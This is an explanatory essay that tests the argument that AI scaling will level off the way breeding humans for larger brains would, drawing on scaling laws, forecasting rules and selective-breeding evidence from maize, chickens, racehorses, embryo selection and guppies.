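# Does scaling intelligence hit limits, as breeding humans for larger brains would?

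## The argument and the terms it uses

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means increasing one input or property of a system, such as the size of a model or the amount of text it learns from, in the hope of making the system more intelligent. It has shaped the development of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Some of those trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Gary Marcus (2025), a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the longest-standing critics of scaling, estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea by early 2025.

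Sceptics answer that nothing scales for ever, and some point to biology. If humans were bred for larger brains, the early generations might well be cleverer. But at some point babies' heads would no longer fit through the birth canal, or their brains would need more energy than people could get from food, or a bigger brain would stop being a better one. The sceptics expect ever larger AI models to hit similar limits. The breeding programme is only a thought experiment, and the grave moral objections to it do not affect the inference.

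### The argument in steps

1. Any property, pushed far enough, meets a limit.
2. Selecting humans for larger brains would meet one.
3. Scaling AI models is relevantly similar to selecting humans for larger brains.
4. So the gains in capability from scaling AI models will level off.

Premise 1 is close to a truism, since any process that uses matter and energy will run short of one or the other if it grows without end. Premise 2 follows from it, and strictly so does the conclusion, because if every property meets a limit, model size does too. The breeding example isn't needed to show that a limit exists, but it suggests that the limit is near, because it is hard to imagine a human head working at twice its present size. Whether that suggestion carries over to machines depends entirely on premise 3, where "relevantly similar" has to mean that whatever would stop the breeders has a counterpart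 in a data centre.

The central term on the breeding side of the comparison is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from the summed effects of genes passed from parents to offspring. A breeder can work only with that share. If people differed in brain size only because of childhood nutrition, choosing large-brained parents would not change the next generation's average.

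Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next piece of text more probable.

The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its error on that piece is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable.

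Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Three links between effort and results

"Scaling meets a limit" can mean several things, because a chain of three links runs from the breeder's or engineer's effort to anything useful.

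The first step in the argument is that more effort produces a larger brain or model. Breeders get larger brains by selecting for them over generations, and companies get larger models by spending money on chips, electricity and data. Growth stops if the population runs out of inherited variation, or if a company can't get more chips or text.

The argument also requires greater size to bring more intelligence, which it does not always do. Douglas Fox noted in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) that a cow's brain is well over 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Brain size is a proxy, something measurable that people select for in place of what they want, and a proxy can increase without a matching increase in what they want. Stephen Wolfram raises a related doubt in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* about neural networks, the kind of program that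 language models are. They can easily contain millions of internal concepts that have no human word, but he asks whether these concepts would be useful in themselves or are only by-products of compressing data.

Finally, intelligence has to bring results, and this can take time even for a brilliant chemist, who still has to wait for a reaction to finish. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish this link from the previous one in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that more hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that an increase in intelligence may not always produce a matching increase in power.

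Results = *h*(*g*(*f*(effort))), where *f* turns effort into size, *g* turns size into intelligence and *h* turns intelligence into results. A cap on any one of these functions caps the results for that system, but we can't infer anything from that cap alone about the other two functions, or about the same function in a different system. If no baby with a head larger than today's largest could survive birth, the breeding programme would stop at once with *f* at its cap, and the breeders would have learned nothing about *g*, which determines whether a larger brain would think better. Yet *g* is the function most likely to have something in common with machines. So anyone who argues from breeding to AI has to name the function that hits a limit in humans and explain why the same function should hit a limit in a computer.

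### Three kinds of limit

Links can also fail in different ways. A hard ceiling is a level the output cannot pass, however much the input increases. With diminishing returns, each added unit of input still helps, but less than the one before. A side effect is damage or expense that grows with the scaled property and can end the scaling before it reaches a ceiling. The table gives invented numbers for each, with size in arbitrary units and intelligence as a test score.

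| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Diminishing returns | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Side cost (share of the energy budget in brackets) | 100 (10%) | 110 (20%) | 120 (40%) | 130 (80%) | unaffordable (160%) |

In the row for diminishing returns, every doubling of size adds ten points. Going from 1 to 2 adds ten points for one extra unit, while going from 8 to 16 adds the same ten points for eight. The return per unit falls steeply, but the score has no ceiling, since enough doublings can reach any score. Graphs can hide this decline. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this complaint about the best-known charts from OpenAI's 2020 paper, in which error seems to fall steadily. Their axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the resources by the same factor.

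In the side-cost row, the score is still climbing when scaling stops, and a cheaper source of energy would let scaling resume. The three rows are identical up to size 4, so someone who had watched the system grow from 1 to 4 could not tell from the scores alone which limit lay ahead, or whether it was one step away or fifty.

### Who has made versions of the argument

Most of the writers sceptics can cite supply only one part of the argument. Fox's article in Scientific American supplies premise 2. It collects reasons to think that physics might stop neurons from supporting much greater intelligence than ours, mostly to do with energy, wiring and noise. The experts he cites are more measured than the article's title. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it "very likely" that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist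 at Cambridge, doubts that brains face any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, but expects each further investment to be less worthwhile. The article gives reasons both for and against premise 3. Computer chips face a version of the same trade-off between information, energy and noise, but engineers can start a design over, while evolution can only modify the parts that animals already have.

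Others point to harmful side effects. Thomas Hills of the University of Warwick and a co-author looked to evolution to explain why humans are no smarter than they are. They concluded that some unintended consequence would most likely offset any further gain, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Is this as smart as we get?* reports. For example, babies with bigger brains could mean more deaths in childbirth, and a wider pelvis would change how the mother stands and walks. Policy Horizons Canada's *Uplift and the 'grey ceiling'* (2019), a government foresight note on making animals more intelligent, raises the possibility that a "grey ceiling" may have held back brains in the past. The name is misleading, since the note describes a trade-off with digestion and reproduction, not a fixed limit. The trade-off has some experimental support. Guppies that scientists bred for larger brains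 had smaller guts and fewer offspring, according to Scientific American's *Expensive Organs*.

Daniel Graham, a computational neuroscientist at Hobart and William Smith Colleges, discussed breeding for larger brains in "Can a bigger brain be engineered?", a 2021 essay for *Psychology Today* and the last in a series of three. Mind Matters' *Can Science Really Engineer a Bigger Human Brain?* summarises the series with long quotations. Selection can increase brain size, at least in fish. After a few generations, large-brained guppies had 5 to 10 percent more brain mass than small-brained ones. Graham doubts the benefit. The large-brained females were better at finding food but the males were not, and in later experiments brain size made little difference to finding mates. It is also unclear whether humans need the extra tissue. Measurements of fossil skulls suggest that our brains shrank by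 about 10 percent over the last 30,000 years, while people developed art, architecture and eventually cities. Graham would rather raise intelligence by giving people stimulating surroundings.

This challenges the links after the one from effort to size, but the historical part is weaker than it looks. If achievement rose sharply while brains shrank, something other than brain size, presumably accumulated culture, drove the rise. We still don't know what larger brains would have added. The mixed results in guppies are better evidence, though finding food in a fish tank is very different from human reasoning.

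Marcus's argument does not rely on biology. In a 2022 essay, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", he wrote that scaling laws are not universal laws like gravity but "mere observations that might not hold forever". He compared them to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He repeated the point in the *New York Times* in September 2025, calling the laws "hypotheses based on historical trends" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Flash!: Bigger computers do not just start acting like minds*, 2025).

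Marcus is right on this narrow point, and prominent people on the other side agree. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in late 2024 that scaling laws are empirical observations, not physical laws. A curve fitted to past models may not hold for models outside the fitted range. But that is not evidence that the trend will break, and Moore's law is an awkward example for a sceptic to choose, because anyone who dismissed it as a mere trend in its early years would have been wrong for decades.

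Marcus's second objection is to the link from size to intelligence. Word prediction improves smoothly along these curves, but he denies that predicting words amounts to comprehension. This objection would apply even if the curves continued forever.

### The reply that skulls do not bind machines

Opponents of the argument dispute premise 3. In *The White House agrees you have a small brain* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2023), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that brains have to save energy, grow from a limited set of genes, and fold up inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. Artificial networks have none of these problems, and the only limit he sees on their size is the supply of computing power. He expects intelligence to keep rising in artificial brains 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger than ours, though he allows that a shortage of data or money might stall progress for a while.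 *Plenty of Room Above Us*, from the earlier online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly argues that human ability stopped where it did because of slow neurons and narrow birth canals, not because it reached a natural plateau.

Hoel makes two claims, one better supported than the other. The first is that no birth canal constrains a data centre, which is plainly true and removes one famous obstacle on the link from effort to size. The second claim, about the next link, is that intelligence keeps rising with size. His ground is that nobody had yet seen the rise stop. By his rough figures, GPT-4, then the leading model, had about 1 trillion adjustable connections, against perhaps 100 trillion in a human brain. Speaking of brains 1,000 times larger than ours extends a historical trend very far, which is the habit Marcus warns against.

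Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI will meet bottlenecks and plateaus. They deny only that these must lie close to the human range, because brains have limitations that machines lack. One is speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the same website, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Humans also reproduce more slowly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) repeats the book's point that an AI can copy itself almost at once, whereas producing a human adult takes about 20 years.

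*But won’t we run out of data before AI goes all the way?* makes a similar argument about shortages. Humans learn from far less data than today's models and run on about 100 watts, so neither data nor power can be a fundamental obstacle to general intelligence. The human example shows that human-level intelligence is possible with that little data and power. It doesn't show whether shortages would limit intelligence above that level, so there the argument has to rest on physics.

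It also does not show that enlarging present models would get there. Yudkowsky and Soares expect laboratories that run out of data to invent methods that need less of it, and they admit that AI could still hit "some sort of wall" for a time. A defender of the breeding argument could accept nearly all of this, because step 4 is the claim that gains from scaling will level off, which is compatible with large gains from other sources.

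### Where the limit lies

Premise 1 can be true even if the limit is so far above human intelligence that it makes no practical difference, so a forecaster needs to know where the limit is. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a collection of sceptical arguments, shows how easily people on either side forget this. In its best-known image, a scientist proposes to reach the moon by ladder because a ladder's height rises in direct proportion to the material used. The scientist is right about the proportion, but the plan is hopeless. The collection also describes a program that stores all the text it has seen and looks up the most common continuation. Given enough text and memory, this program would eventually predict as well as any program could, but nobody thinks it is a practical route to intelligence. The claims that scaling must stop somewhere and that it will get there eventually can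 both be true, but they are of little use without an amount of data, compute or money attached.

People can sometimes predict where growth will level off. Scott Alexander gives two examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs faster and faster, then flattens.) An epidemic flattens as it runs out of people to infect, and someone who knows the rate of spread and the size of the population can estimate when. A good engineer could have worked out that ramjet aircraft have a maximum speed of about 3,500 km/h.

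Without such knowledge, forecasters tend to predict a slowdown too early. Official projections for solar power made this mistake year after year. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted flattening curves to AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it succeeds at half the time. According to Alexander, the next model exceeded the team's forecast.

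Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a process that nobody understands, under which we expect the process to last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has run for *t* years has a chance of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running at least *s* years more. Dating the scaling era from 2019 gives *t* = 7, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years, and a chance of 1 − 7/9, about 22 percent, of ending within two. Alexander says he does not know whether this form suits AI. The rule is also a stopgap that any real knowledge of the mechanism should replace. Geneticists have such knowledge of selective breeding, because they understand fairly well what drives the change from one generation to the next and what makes it run out.

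## How selective breeding changes a trait and where it stops

Breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The selection response, *R*, is the average of the parents' offspring minus the same population average. Offspring keep only a share of their parents' advantage, equal to the heritability, *h*².

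Suppose a trait has an average of 100, a heritability of 0.5 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. The SD measures spread, and about two-thirds of individuals lie within one SD of the average. A breeder who keeps roughly the best 5 percent gets parents who average 2 SDs above the herd's average, or 120. So *S* is 20, *R* is 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the next generation averages 110. The next round of selection starts from there. If nothing else changed, the following generations would average 120, 130, 140 and 150. The average animal in the fifth generation would then match one that the original herd produced about once in 3.5 million births. Breeders can go past anything in the original herd because they combine in one animal useful gene variants that were scattered among many.

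### Why the response slows

The equation strictly applies only to the first generation, as Hill (2010) points out in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*. Selection changes how common each variant is, and therefore how much variation is left to select on.

A variant is fixed once every member of the population carries it. The animals then no longer differ at that place in the genome, so the breeder has nothing to select there. This happens within a few generations if five genes control the trait, but if thousands do, selection barely changes how common each variant is, and the variation lasts much longer.

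Inbreeding also uses up variation. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so a small herd can lose a useful variant by chance. *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding* describes how chance fixes some less desirable variants in small breeding populations while selection makes good ones more common. Once every member of the population carries only the worse version of a gene, selection cannot bring the better one back.

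Natural selection can also oppose the breeder. If the most extreme animals are less fertile or die young, the ones the breeder most wants leave the fewest offspring. Mice bred for wheel running and mice bred for nest building stopped responding to selection after about 20 to 25 generations. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* suggests that opposing natural selection, rather than a lack of variation, may have been the reason.

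A trait can stop responding to selection because the population has run out of genetic variation for it or because something else is holding it back, and a graph of the trait levels off in either case. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit flies bred for and against resistance to alcohol fumes. After 25 generations, the resistant flies withstood the fumes for about 18 minutes, the sensitive ones for under 3, and the unselected ones for about 8. Ten more generations of selection changed almost nothing. Reversing the selection is one way to find out why a trait has stopped changing. If it changes readily in the other direction, the population still has variation, and something else was holding the trait back.

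### Robertson's upper limit

In 1960 the Edinburgh geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how far selection could change a trait before inbreeding used up the genetic variation. This limit depends on the effective population size, *Nₑ*, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. *Nₑ* can be far smaller than the actual number of animals. A herd of 100 cows and one bull has an effective size of about 4, because every calf gets half its genes from the same bull.

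Chance removes a fraction 1/(2*Nₑ*) of the genetic variation in each generation. If the response shrinks in proportion, the total response is the sum of a geometric series:

*R*₁ + *R*₁(1 − 1/(2*Nₑ*)) + *R*₁(1 − 1/(2*Nₑ*))² + … = 2*Nₑ* × *R*₁

So the total can be at most 2*Nₑ* times the first generation's response. In the example above, an effective size of 10 would cut the gain by 5 percent each generation. The average after five generations would be about 145 instead of 150, and it could never pass 300.

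| Effective size | Variation lost per generation | Greatest total response, in first-generation responses | Generations to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 5% | 20 | 14 |
| 46 | 1.1% | 92 | 63 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 |

The row for 46 corresponds to a real population, the Longshanks mice, which researchers bred for longer shin bones. Although there were only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation, the mice's shins kept lengthening and were still far from the limit at generation 17.

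Robertson assumed that very many genes each add a small amount to the trait, that population size and the strength of selection stay constant, and that natural selection does not interfere. If some genes have large effects, selection fixes them early and the total response is lower. He also left out new mutations, which can carry a population past his limit. Hill estimates that they add genetic variation equal to about a thousandth of the environmental variation each generation, which accumulates slowly. Flour beetles selected for heavier pupae were still gaining after 130 generations, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that new mutations are the best explanation. Even populations that start with no genetic variation respond after a delay, according to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*.

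The last row matters most for the imagined human programme. With an effective population size of 500 and 25 years per generation, inbreeding would take about 17,000 years to use up half the potential. Selection would not reach the 1,000 in that row, because long before then the useful variants would all be fixed or the people would no longer be viable. But a large programme would not run out of variation soon.

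### Maize selected since 1896

The longest test of this began at the University of Illinois in 1896 with a single population of maize. Each year the researchers measured the oil or protein in the kernels. In some lines they planted seed only from the plants with the most, and in others only from those with the least. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations.

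| | Starting population | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The high and low oil lines ended up about 32 standard deviations apart, measured by the variation in the original population. The high line moved perhaps 25 of those, and it was still responding to selection.

The lines bred for low oil and low protein did stop changing. Oil content came so close to zero that breeders could no longer measure differences between plants, and low protein ran into a physiological limit, according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*. Zero oil is a hard limit because a kernel can't contain less than none. When the researchers reversed the selection on some of the low lines at generation 48, halfway through the experiment, oil and protein rose again quickly, so those lines still had genetic variation at that point.

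Selection seems to have kept working for so long because many genes affect oil content. A cross between the high and low oil lines at generation 70 revealed at least 50 regions of the genome that contribute to the difference between them, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that none accounted for more than 2 percent of that difference.

### Broiler chickens

Growth involves the whole animal, so the harmful side effects of selecting for it are much easier to see than with a simple chemical property such as a seed's oil content. In 2014 Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta compared three strains of broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat. One strain had not been selected since 1957, another had not been selected since 1978, and the third was a commercial bird of 2005. The team raised 180 chicks of each on the same feed in the same building, so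 the differences between strains were genetic. At 56 days the birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. The 56-day weight therefore rose by about 3.4 percent a year up to 1978 and 3.2 percent a year after it, so progress hardly slowed in half a century.

Breeders selected broilers hard for breast meat, and the birds' muscle outgrew the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that this mismatch can leave the blood short of oxygen and predispose birds to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly that often kills them. The legs suffer too. The heavier breast shifts the bird's balance and widens its stance, and skeletal defects became more common as growth sped up. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a review from September 2026, cautions that fast growth does not inevitably cause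 heart failure.

Broiler growth may also be near a limit. Broilers now reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in about 34 days. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that breeding them to the apparent biological limit would save only another 1.2 days. It also estimates that a healthier, slow-growing bird that took 56 days to reach that weight would need 27 percent more feed energy. So for most of the period, the main limit on broiler breeding was harm to the birds, which farmers were willing to accept, and a hard biological limit became apparent only near the end.

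### Racehorses

Racehorses are the sceptics' best example. Breeders have selected thoroughbreds for speed for centuries, with a lot of money at stake. In 2008 Mark Denny, a biologist at Stanford, found that winning speeds in the three American Triple Crown races had stopped rising by the 1970s. He concluded that the horses were close to a maximum speed.

In 2015, Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson of the University of Exeter re-examined whether racehorses were still getting faster. Denny had used the winning times of a few famous races over middle and long distances. Sharman and Wilson used a much larger set of British results over all distances and allowed for conditions such as soft ground. They found that horses were still getting faster, mostly in sprints, but that the best horses seemed to be levelling off over middle and long distances.

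It is unclear which limit caused the plateau at longer distances. It could be a hard limit, since a running horse needs heart, lungs, muscle and bone to work together at high load. But Sharman and Wilson noted that breeders may have turned to producing sprinters, in which case speed over longer distances stopped improving because breeders no longer selected for it. Anyone who looked only at the Kentucky Derby would have wrongly concluded that thoroughbreds as a whole had stopped getting faster.

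### Hsu's estimate of the headroom for intelligence

In the sceptics' thought experiment, breeders select for brain size, but they could select for intelligence directly, using test scores. The physicist Stephen Hsu has made the best-known case that this could raise intelligence very far. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he argues that the genetic variants already present in living people could combine to produce someone as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the average person. Von Neumann was a mathematician famous among other geniuses for the speed of his thinking.

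The calculation treats intelligence as the sum of *N* small genetic effects. In a random draw of *N* variants, favourable and unfavourable ones mostly cancel, so people differ by only about √*N* variants. If *N* is 10,000, one SD corresponds to about 100 extra favourable variants. Someone like John von Neumann, at perhaps 6 SDs above average, would have 600 extra. He would still lack several thousand more, and someone with essentially all the favourable variants would be about √*N* = 100 SDs above average.

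The figure of 100 SDs is a simplification that ignores how common the variants are. Hsu elsewhere gives a more realistic example, in which each harmful variant has a frequency of 10 percent. The average person then carries 1,000 of them, someone 3 SDs above average carries 900, and someone 3 SDs below carries 1,100. One SD is about 33 variants, so removing all 1,000 would gain about 30 SDs rather than 100. The total of 10,000 variants is also a rough guess. Hsu derived it from genetic differences among several thousand people, and the noise in the method was somewhat larger than the signal. Still, 30 SDs would be an enormous gain, and even if there were only a tenth as many variants, removing them would gain about 10.

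All of this depends on the effects of genes adding up, and Hsu gives two main reasons to think they do. First, relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share. The correlation is 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart, and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. If special combinations of genes mattered a lot, ordinary siblings would resemble each other much less than half as closely as identical twins, because they seldom inherit the same combinations. Second, selection works mainly on effects that add up, because sexual reproduction scrambles combinations before offspring can inherit them.

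### What embryo selection could achieve

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how quickly embryo selection could collect these variants. In embryo selection, a couple has several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory predicts a trait for each from its DNA, and doctors implant the one with the highest prediction. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that one round would have modest effects, while many rounds could have very large ones.

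The gain from one round follows from a short formula. IQ has an SD of 15 points, and about half of the additive genetic variation in a population appears between siblings. If a predictor captures a share *v* of the variation in IQ, the best of *n* embryos should beat the average embryo by

15 × *k* × √(*v*/2)

where *k* is how many SDs the best of *n* random draws typically lies above the average. For 10 draws *k* is 1.54, for 100 it is 2.51 and for 1,000 it is 3.24. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates match a *v* of 0.5, which gives gains of 11.5, 18.8 and 24.3 points. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 multiplies the work by a hundred and only about doubles the gain, a textbook case of diminishing returns. Repeating the choice over generations works much better, because each round starts from the last one's gain. They put ten generations of picking the best of ten at somewhat under 130 points.

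Later estimates of *v* have come down a long way.

| What the predictor captures | Share of IQ variation | Gain from the best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| All additive effects (Shulman and Bostrom) | 50% | 11.5 points |
| All effects of common variants (Branwen) | 33% | 9 points |
| The most a predictor could capture within families (Gusev) | 14% | 6 points |
| What existing scores capture (Gusev) | 4.9% | 3.6 points |

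The second row comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. After accounting for the embryos that real IVF patients lose along the way, Branwen estimated that selection using the best predictor of 2016 would gain well under one IQ point. The last two rows use figures from the geneticist Sasha Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The formula gives a gain of 3.6 points with existing polygenic scores. For comparison, Gusev notes that a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

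The drop within families occurs because researchers build predictors by comparing unrelated people, and some variants are associated with high scores only because the parents who carry them also provide better schooling or a richer home. Siblings share that home, so these variants don't help predict which sibling will score higher. In one large British sample, the variants' direct effects on IQ and their association through parents tended to be in opposite directions, which Gusev takes as a sign of some bias that nobody yet understands. Even so, Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, reports that companies already offer tests to help parents choose embryos deemed "intelligent".

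All this counts heavily against promises of brilliant children from one round of IVF. It matters much less for Hsu's estimate, which concerns the total possible gain, because a poor predictor reduces the gain from each round of selection. The Illinois maize breeders had no genetic predictor for most of the century and continued selecting by measuring the oil directly.

### Does adding up still work far from the average?

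Hsu has a more serious problem: his evidence comes from people within a few SDs of the average. In his example, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants. Over such a narrow range, a straight line fits almost any smooth curve well. A person with none of these variants would be ten times as far from the average as the most extreme people in the example, and the curve might flatten or turn down before that point. Hill, who broadly favors simple additive models, gives the same warning about data from ordinary populations: "we should not necessarily infer wholly additive effects from additive variance".

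The maize is again the best evidence for Hsu. By generation 70 the two oil lines were far outside the original range, and when researchers crossed them, the genes still acted almost additively. Height is a smaller example. The former basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is 2.29 metres tall, carries an exceptional number of ordinary height-raising variants, as the additive model would predict. So genetic effects can still add up far outside the usual range, at least for kernel oil and height.

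Each gene also affects several traits. Hill describes a study of around 600 lines of fruit flies, each with a piece of DNA inserted at a different place in the genome. About 17 percent of the insertions changed the flies' sensitivity to alcohol, and 34 percent changed how they moved in response to a stimulus. With that much overlap, breeders can't change one trait a lot without changing others.

*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, argues that the overlap is mostly harmless because the variants behind different diseases are nearly uncorrelated. Where they do overlap, reducing the risk of one disease usually slightly reduces the risk of another. This is reassuring for small changes but doesn't cover large ones, because these correlations also come from ordinary people.

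### Chicken weight or running speed?

The same essay gives the most quoted number in this dispute: breeders have made chickens about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors, the red junglefowl, mostly by collecting existing variants. The essay compares this to breeding a human 14 feet tall. Hsu had used the chicken example earlier. In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), the biologist PZ Myers ridiculed the idea of adding up favourable variants, and Hsu answered in *this is for pz meyers* (2016) that chicken breeders had done exactly that.

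A gain of 40 SDs is less extraordinary than it sounds, because an SD measures how much individuals differ, and they may not differ much. If the SD of weight is a tenth of the average, an animal 40 SDs above average weighs five times the average. IQ gains can't be converted this way because the scores only rank people against one another, so "40 SDs smarter" does not correspond to any known amount of ability, and no test could measure it.

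In the comments on the essay, a reader asked why IQ should behave like chicken weight rather than running speed, which is limited by mechanics. The author replied that the human gene pool holds enough additive variation for a predicted IQ of around 1,700. He conceded that the birth canal and the body's energy supply would probably interfere well before that, and that even an IQ of 300 might require changes to other parts of human nature.

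Intelligence may respond to breeding more like speed than weight. Extra tissue almost anywhere adds weight, and farmers provide the food, warmth and protection that a clumsy giant bird needs. Thinking, like running, depends on many parts working well together. Natural selection probably favoured both for a long time before any breeder did, and may have used up the easy gains. Hill notes that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction usually respond faster to selection downwards than upwards, as one would expect if they were already near a plateau. But such traits also tend to have low heritability, while Hsu puts the heritability of adult intelligence above one half under good conditions, close to that of height, which would be unusual for a trait that selection had pushed to its limit.

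On this evidence, breeding directly for intelligence could probably raise the average by several SDs, since people that far above average already exist and some of them are healthy. Claims of 30 or 100 SDs assume that the response to selection stays linear, which nobody has tested for any mental trait. Harmful side effects, like the broilers' heart and leg problems, are most likely to stop such a programme, because variation in thousands of genes would take a long time to run out. Breeding for larger brains, as in the sceptics' analogy, would be a harder way to raise intelligence, because it works only to the extent that the same genes affect both traits.

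## How much intelligence a larger brain brings

The guppy experiments that Graham discussed are a small-scale version of the sceptics' breeding programme. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal, then at Uppsala University, and colleagues reported how selecting guppies for brain size had changed their brains and their ability to learn.

### Guppies bred for brain size

*A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team bred fish for brain size relative to body length. They started with three populations of 75 pairs. Because nobody can weigh the brain of a living fish, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each pair by how much heavier their brains were than usual for fish of that length. In each population, they bred one line from the offspring of the top 15 pairs and another from the offspring of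 the bottom 15. Repeating this every generation gave three large-brained and three small-brained lines. With only one line of each kind, any difference in learning could have been an accident of inbreeding.

Brain size responded quickly to selection in guppies, with male offspring keeping about 45 percent of their parents' advantage. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports the gap between the lines up to the fourth generation. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) measured the gap in fifth-generation females in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*.

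| Generation | Brain size gap, males | Brain size gap, females |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 13.8% (36 fish) | no figure |
| 5 | no figure | 15.4% |

The gap in brain size between the large-brained and small-brained guppies was still widening in the fifth generation. If the two lines had moved equally far from the starting population, the large-brained fish had brains only about 7 percent bigger than an ordinary guppy's.

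A guppy's brain weighs about 5 milligrams and has some 4 million neurons. Marhounová and colleagues counted 11.9 percent more neurons in the large-brained females, so within this species, brain size is a fair proxy for neuron count.

### Did the larger brains learn better?

The 2013 experiment tested whether guppies could learn to tell two symbols from four. The fish got food only beside the card with the right number. Later, the team showed them both cards without food and recorded which one they swam toward first. After two generations of selection, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference in males.

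The researchers suspected that food was the wrong reward for males, whose breeding success depends more on finding females, so they put 36 males through a metre-long maze once a day for two weeks, with a female at the end. On the first day, the large-brained and small-brained males took about equally long. Over the last three days, the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. This is a clearer benefit for males than Graham's account of the guppy work suggests.

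A harder test gave a mixed result. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, taught 96 female fish that a shrimp lay under a red disc or a yellow one. Large-brained and small-brained fish learned this equally well. The researchers then switched the colours after every 30 trials, ten times in all. An animal that grasps the pattern should adapt faster with each switch, but both groups made more errors as the switches went on. The large-brained fish learned faster within each round, but they made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, apparently because they remembered the old rule better.

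Boussard and colleagues conclude that the difference in brain size was large enough to improve learning and memory but too small to produce the kind of new strategy that separates some species from others. Perhaps a much larger difference would produce one, but we can't learn that from these fish.

Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the original test had measured learning. For example, the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Or the large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the training food was the only food the fish got, and all of them ate it. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference for either number. The maze experiment is a further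 answer because it used a different task and reward.

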